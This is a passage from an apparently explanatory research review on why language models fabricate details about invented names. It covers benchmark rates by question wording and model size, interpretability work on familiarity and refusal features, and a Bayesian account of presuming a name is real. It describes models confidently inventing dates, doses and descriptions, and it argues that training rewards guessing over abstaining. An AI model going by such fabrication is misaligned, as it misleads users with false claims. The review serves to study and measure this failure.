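For the invented bacteria, the result depends on whether "limited" counts as a claim of knowledge. If it does, models claimed knowledge of 0.5% to 92% of the names. On their project page, Münch and colleagues also report only the claims of moderate or extensive knowledge, which the strongest models made for at most 0.5% of the names and the weakest for about 65%. Comparisons of the four recipes should use both measures, since including a real genus might increase only claims of limited knowledge.

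### Changing the question instead of the name

Keeping the names fixed and changing the question is far easier than changing only a name's realism. Across all the sources in their full benchmark, Jung and Gonen found an average fabrication rate of 16.2% when they asked whether a thing existed and 33.4% when they asked what it was or meant. The names were identical, so neither their subject nor their realism can explain the difference.

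For some models, the fabrication rate depends heavily on which question is asked. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from 2025, reasons before it answers. On its lowest reasoning setting, it accepted 4.68% of a set of invented events, works and places when asked whether they existed, but 80.39% of the same set when asked where they took place or could be found. Two testers who each used only one of these questions would have reached opposite conclusions about the model.

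Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern with dates. It wrongly confirmed 10.02% of the names in the full benchmark when asked whether they existed, but supplied a date for only 1.44%. A question about a date requires a precise answer, and Jung and Gonen suggest that loosely constrained questions are more dangerous. In a smaller set of terms, models also fabricated more when asked about a term's origin, uses or relation to other terms than when asked for a date or place.

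Answering "No, that is not a real term" to an existence question counts as an abstention, but to abstain on "What does it mean?", the model has to challenge the question. Some of the difference between 16.2% and 33.4% may therefore reflect how easy it is to abstain on each question. This is a real effect of wording, but it is separate from the model's belief about whether the term exists.

Adding an explicit way out does not always help. Münch and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B three versions of their question about the invented bacteria:

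| Version of the question | Invented names accepted |
|---|---|
| Brief, with no "NA" option | 98% |
| Brief, with an "NA" option | 97.5% |
| Detailed definitions, with an "NA" option | 74% |

Permission to answer "NA" made almost no difference until the question also defined each level of knowledge. In the middle row, the model accepted 195 of 200 names, so it must have accepted at least 45 of the 50 pairs of English words, even though it could have said that it knew nothing. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted no more than 1.5% of the names on any version of the question, so different wording could not have lowered their rates much.

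The tone of a request can matter as well. Dasu and colleagues put their programming requests into ten everyday settings. The fabrication rate was 64% when the request was for a company's internal documentation, compared with 44% for a "quick question" and 43% for somebody learning the language. The difference between the documentation setting and the two question-like settings was 21 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 34). Rates for requests that involved pressure from a deadline or a boss fell in between, so urgency doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers think models are more compliant when the work sounds already approved.

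This is weaker evidence than the comparison between existence and meaning, because each request appeared in only one setting, so the documentation requests and the beginner's questions asked for different things. The order of the settings stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the type of request, which helps, but there were only 23 documentation requests.

Overall, they found that the particular request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the particular model 15%. The requests ranged from invented packages to impossible algorithms, and each combined a task, a programming language, a setting and sometimes a name, so these figures don't show that names matter more than models. But because outcomes depended so much on the request, a benchmark could be misleading if its easy names happened to come with its easy questions.

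### Pokémon names in medication lists

Henry and colleagues found that models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs, although nobody designed those names to imitate medicines. A name therefore does not have to look like a drug name for a model to accept it as one. Models are also likely to have information about Pokémon, so their responses could have identified the names as coming from a game.

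The list itself probably accounts for much of this result. Placing an unfamiliar word among a patient's prescriptions presupposes that it is a drug, much as "the city of Staakess" presupposes a city. If so, a convincing setting can make a question realistic even when the name is unsuitable.

The Pokémon example is not decisive, because some of the names could pass for brands of medicine. "Snorlax", for instance, ends like the laxatives Dulcolax and MiraLAX. The finding also shows only that models can accept a name that wasn't invented for the purpose. They might still accept carefully invented drug names more often. A tester could find out by putting both kinds of name into the same lists, along with some ordinary English words, and comparing how often models accept each.

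### Larger and newer models

Fabrication rates often differ more between models than between names. On Jung and Gonen's full benchmark, the average rate was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. A claim that realistic names increase fabrication by a fixed amount therefore means little without the model's name and date.

Larger models do not reliably fabricate less. Among the Qwen 3 models, released in 2025, the fabrication rate on the meaning of invented events, works and places fell from 31.00% for the smallest to 9.92% for the one with 14 billion parameters, then rose to 23.50% for the one with 32 billion. Medical training also has mixed effects. It made Meditron3 worse in the drug-name study, and on invented medical terms BioMistral 7B did worse than the general model it came from (76.02% against 66.79%). On the same terms, however, Google's MedGemma 4B had a rate of 47.22%,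 about half that of the general model Gemma 3 4B (90.13%).

Dasu and colleagues found that fabrication fell less with model size when the invented item was plausible. On theoretical impossibilities, the rate fell from 84% in models of up to about 7 billion parameters to 32% in those with at least 80 billion. On plausible but nonexistent packages and software features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. Two models from the same family, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, had rates of 79% and 80% on these plausible inventions.

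This pattern gives some support to a modified form of the claim about realism. Larger models seem to get better at spotting requests that conflict with something well known, and a plausible package name has no such conflict. But asking for an impossible algorithm is different from using an unrealistic name. To test the modified claim, a study would have to check whether larger models improve more on clumsy invented package names than on convincing ones.

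The study includes several open-weight models from 2026, and these vary as much as their predecessors:

| Model | Fabrication rate on all 270 requests |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 23% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 29% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 40% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51% |

MiniMax-M3 had the lowest fabrication rate in the study and was the only model to do much better on plausible inventions, at 31%. It still fabricated on half of the 22 requests for invented npm and Rust packages. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS 120B, both from 2025, fabricated on all 22. MiniMax-M3's caution also kept it from answering 28 of 361 prompts, including 8 that had a good solution, because it was still reasoning when it reached its output limit.

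Several leading commercial models from 2025 had very low fabrication rates on the invented bacteria. Münch and colleagues report that GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of the names and xAI's Grok 4 rejected 96.0%. GPT-5-nano rejected the most, 99.5%, but it also answered "NA" for about twice as many real species as most other models did, so part of its score came from answering "NA" more often in general. These low rates may not carry over to other tasks, because the models only had to choose a label and were told when to choose "NA".

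None of these benchmarks includes the strongest commercial models of late 2026. The models also answered without searching the web, whereas many current chat products search before they reply. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helps a model abstain, probably because the search finds nothing under the invented name. They expect searching to help less with rare real terms, which return a few results, and in languages with fewer web pages. Some organisations, particularly in health care and national security, may not allow web searches.

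The effect of realism is harder to measure when fabrication is rare. Suppose a model fabricates details for 1% of clumsy names and 3% of convincing ones. A tester would need roughly 760 names in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 names per group, as in the bacteria study, the tester would expect an average of 0.5 fabrications among the clumsy names and 1.5 among the convincing ones. If the rates were 30% and 50%, about 90 names per group would be enough.

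## Why a realistic name draws a fabricated answer

A realistic name could draw a fabricated answer because the model mistakenly registers it as familiar. The model could also build an answer from the words in the name, even if the whole name is unfamiliar. Or it could treat the name as real by default, since most well-formed names that users ask about are real.

More than one of these explanations may be right, but they lead to different predictions. If misplaced familiarity is the cause, the model's internal signal of familiarity should be stronger for the invented names it describes than for those it declines to describe. If the parts of a name supply the content, changing a part should change what the model makes up. If the model treats the names it is asked about as real by default, telling it that many are invented should make it fabricate less.

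Researchers have measured familiarity with names inside models and, to a lesser extent, the influence of a name's parts. The idea that models presume a named thing exists is so far only an interpretation of their answers.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a familiarity signal in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate signals, called latents, with only a few active at once. At the last token of a name, some latents were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown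 ones, across all four types.

One unknown-entity latent was active for "Wilson Brown", a nonexistent basketball player, and for the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". These titles each change one word of a real one, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", so familiar words don't always make the whole name register as known. These examples don't show how often this happens.

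To test whether the latents affect answers, the researchers artificially strengthened them. When they strengthened the unknown-entity latent, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The model normally declined to discuss Wilson Brown, but it made up details about him when they strengthened the known-entity latent. Across the 100 questions, however, strengthening that latent reduced refusals only slightly. Strengthening the latents had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama.

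### A refusal that known names switch off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's 2024 models. When they asked the model which sport Michael Batkin (an invented name) plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. Without the chat format, it continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

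The difference seems to come from "can't answer" features that are active by default in any chat. An unfamiliar name strengthens them, while a known name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress them, so the model answers. When the researchers artificially activated these "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The researchers also found a case where the "known answer" features misfired without intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model had information about him but not what it needed to answer, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. The features were weakly active, and the model refused to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough.

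The same features could explain fabrication about an invented person only if they also responded to a name that merely resembles known ones, and Batkin's name did not activate them. The researchers also had to change the features far more than they normally vary, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer a question about Jordan.

Some models try to answer by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that Qwen3-1.7B, a small 2025 model, attempts an answer unless something triggers a refusal. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after the study's cutoff date, and none were on obscure earlier facts. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, which refuses by default. Kazei attributes the difference to the later stages of training, when developers turn a text predictor into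 a chat model. The questions were about real things, so the results show what triggers refusal in general, not how either model treats invented names.

### Is the familiarity signal used?

Steering can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally rely on the signal. Che and Li (2026) tested this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, using the Gemma 2 2B latents from Ferrando and colleagues. They reproduced the steering effect, raising abstention on unknown entities from 33% to 79%. But when they set the unknown-entity latent to a high value within its natural range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2).

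They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied each latent's value from one to the other. Copying the value from an unknown entity to a known one reproduced 12% of the natural difference in abstention for the unknown-entity latent and 5% for the known-entity latent, but neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. These latents may therefore indicate familiarity without contributing much to the refusal.

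A broader familiarity signal may matter more. Che and Li repeated the exchange with a direction in the model's activity that separates known from unknown entities:

| Model | Share of the difference reproduced by adding the "unknown" value | Share removed by taking it away |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |

The signal is nearly enough to make Llama abstain, but abstention hardly depends on it at that point in the model. Other components may carry the same information and compensate when the signal is missing.

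Brzezinka (2026) tested this more directly in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* by asking Gemma-4-12B about 42 famous Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The model declined to answer for 24% of the famous athletes, 81% of the obscure ones and 64% of the invented ones. Steering the model along a familiarity direction could raise the refusal rate to 100% for the famous athletes and lower it to zero for the obscure and invented ones.

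The unsteered replies better show how the model normally behaves. Among the obscure and invented athletes, the internal familiarity score barely predicted which ones the model would decline to describe, with an AUROC of about 0.6 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). This counts against the prediction that the invented names a model describes are the ones that register as familiar, although a test with 42 names per group could easily miss a modest relationship.

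In some models, familiarity seems not to affect refusal. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models on invented names like "Roman Lewandowicz", which resembles that of the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Measures of internal activity separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. Yet all but three of the 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes were direct assertions. These models fabricated details about names that registered as unfamiliar, so misplaced familiarity is a poor explanation for their fabrications.

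The internal signal that a name is unfamiliar may come partly from odd spelling. In Brzezinka's study of Gemma-4 and other models, a classifier given only the letters of a name separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.786. Classifiers that used the models' internal activity reached 0.859 to 0.934, so spelling doesn't account for the whole signal.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between detection and refusal in Gemma 2 2B. A classifier using the model's activity separated invented entities such as "Norlandia" from real ones perfectly, but the model fabricated answers about roughly 70% of the invented ones. On a harder set of questions, the model refused 40% of those with obviously invented names, such as "Karvistan", and 13% of those with plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora".

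The perfect detection score came from names that were clearly invented, so it doesn't show that the model detects the plausible fakes and describes them anyway. The model could still have described the Treaty of Valmora because it mistook the name for one it knew. The groups also had only 30 questions each and differed in subject as well as plausibility.

A general tendency to comply could explain why a model answers a question about an unfamiliar name, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", and accepts the false premise that the treaty exists. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that strengthening a small set of neurons associated with hallucination made models more compliant, including with questions that contain false premises. But *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that the original study did not directly measure whether the same neurons are involved in different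 tasks.

### Details supplied by the parts

The parts of a name could explain both why a model answers and why the answer is, for example, that *Koponeniella brandegeei* grows in Mexico. Familiarity could explain only why it answers. The best evidence comes from invented drug names. Changing only a name's ending changed how often models accepted it, and many of their false claims were true of real drugs with similar names.

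Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish between hallucinations based on associations learned in training and those without that basis. Inside a model, the first kind looks much like the recall of a real fact, which makes it hard to detect. If this applies to invented drugs, describing dimicillin as an antibiotic could look much the same inside the model as correctly describing ampicillin, even if the model has no false memory of dimicillin.

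Specific associations also seem to matter more than fame. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) examined questions in which models had to choose between two scientists. Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas a simple preference for famous names should have led to more. For one GPT setting, the error rate was 8.20% in those cases and 13.52% in the others. The study attributes the errors to links between a person and a particular institution, award or field. It did not test whether a model would describe an invented person, so it is better evidence about what models fabricate than about how often they do it.

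If the parts of a name supply the content of a fabricated answer, models should fabricate most when the question asks for something those parts suggest. Jung and Gonen's results with medical names fit this prediction, because familiar disease words raised fabrication much more for questions about meaning than for questions about dates.

But models also give dates for names that contain no hint of one, so the parts of a name can't be the only source. The question can supply some of the content. "Plays the sport of" calls for a sport whoever the subject is, which is enough to explain "Pickleball". Lu and colleagues found that some relations draw more fabrication than others, even with comparable names, which also suggests that the question contributes.

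### Form as evidence of existence

A librarian who gets a request for an unfamiliar but ordinary-looking title will usually assume that the book exists. A model may do the same, and the assumption can be reasonable. Let $R$ mean that a name refers to something real, $W$ that it is well formed, and $N$ that the model has no record of it. If $W$ and $N$ are independent once we know whether the thing is real, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it exists:

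$$\frac{P(R \mid W, N)}{P(\text{not } R \mid W, N)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(W \mid R)}{P(W \mid \text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(N \mid R)}{P(N \mid \text{not } R)}$$

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 95% of the names users ask about are real, and that 90% of real names look well formed to the model, compared with 30% of the others, many of which are garbled or misremembered. Suppose also that the model has no record of 10% of the real names and 98% of the others. The odds are then

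$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.90}{0.30} \times \frac{0.10}{0.98} \approx 5.8$$

which is a probability of about 85%. For a badly formed name, the middle factor becomes 0.10/0.70 and the probability falls to about 22%. With these numbers, it is reasonable to presume that a well-formed name refers to something real even with no record of it, and to doubt a garbled one.

That presumption doesn't justify adding details. A claim about a thing can be true only if the thing exists, so its probability is

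$$P(\text{claim is true}) = P(\text{thing exists}) \times P(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{thing exists})$$

This example uses the invented "Battle of Fort Hama" and keeps the 85%. The probabilities in the middle column are also illustrative, and the one for the year assumes that each of 200 years is equally likely.

| Claim | Probability if the battle happened | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
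| It was a battle | 100% | 85% |
| It took place in or near Hama, Syria | 80% | 68% |
| It took place in 1832 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The model could reasonably say that the name suggests a battle near Hama. But if it gives 1832 as the date, that date is almost certainly wrong, no matter how confident the model should be that the battle happened. The same is true of the dose it gives for an invented drug or the person it credits with describing an invented species.

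Training may encourage the guess anyway. If a wrong answer is penalized no more than "I don't know", even a 0.4% chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. Jung and Gonen cite earlier work linking hallucination to training that encourages models to answer when uncertain. That incentive, rather than any evidence in the name, would explain why a model goes from reasonably presuming that something exists to fabricating a date for it.

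A fabrication test also changes the odds. If half of the names are invented and every name is well formed, the first two factors both equal 1. The odds fall to 0.10/0.98, and the probability that an unrecorded name is real drops from 85% to about 9%. A model that isn't told about the change may fail the test by presuming that such a name is real, even if that presumption works for ordinary users. Its fabrication rate would still fairly measure how it handles fakes, but not how often its presumption is wrong in ordinary use.

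Jung and Gonen found that models behave similarly on invented concepts and rare real ones. This could be because models presume that both exist, or because both kinds of name contain similar parts. The finding doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Names that separate the explanations

Some names and instructions should affect one explanation more than the others:

| Case | If familiarity misfires | If parts supply the content | If form implies existence |
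|---|---|---|---|
| "The Mercer-Higgins exception", with familiar but uninformative parts | Fabrication if the surnames trigger recognition | Little to say about what it exempts | Presumed real, but no basis for details |
| "Tablecillin", an odd name with an informative part | Fabrication if "-cillin" triggers recognition | Described as an antibiotic | More doubt than for "dimicillin" |
| A warning that half the names are invented | Little change | Little change | More abstention |

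Models tended to accept odd names like "tablecillin" as medicines, which favours the parts explanation over inference from form. Inference is still possible, because a question about a drug also presupposes that the drug exists. There is less evidence about names whose parts are familiar but uninformative. Gemma 2 2B declined to describe Wilson Brown and Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to describe Michael Batkin, which suggests that ordinary first names and surnames don't always trigger recognition, but two names are too few to establish a rate.

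None of these studies varied the stated share of invented names. Münch and colleagues offered an "NA" option, which let the model abstain but gave it no information about how likely a name was to be fake. Warning a model that some names are invented could make it more cautious about all names, so the tester would need to include obscure real ones for comparison.

The missing experiment would vary familiarity and information separately, for example with four invented chemical reactions:

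| | Uninformative last word | Informative last word |
|---|---|---|
| Common surnames | The Walker-Hughes reaction | The Walker-Hughes oxidation |
| Rare surnames | The Birtwhistle-Sneddon reaction | The Birtwhistle-Sneddon oxidation |

A study would need hundreds of such names, each checked to confirm that it doesn't refer to anything real. If common surnames raise the fabrication rate regardless of the last word, familiarity is the more likely cause. If "oxidation" raises the rate mainly when the model is asked what the reaction does, the model is probably building its answer from the parts of the name. To test whether the model fabricates because it presumes the names are real, researchers could ask the same questions while varying the share of names they say are invented.

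The tester should also record the familiarity signal for each name before the model answers, then swap the signals between names, keeping them within their natural range. If the signal is stronger for the Walker-Hughes reaction, and moving it to the Birtwhistle-Sneddon reaction makes the model describe that reaction, the result would directly support misplaced familiarity as the explanation. If the swap changes nothing, the result would count against that particular signal, though another part of the model could still carry the same information.
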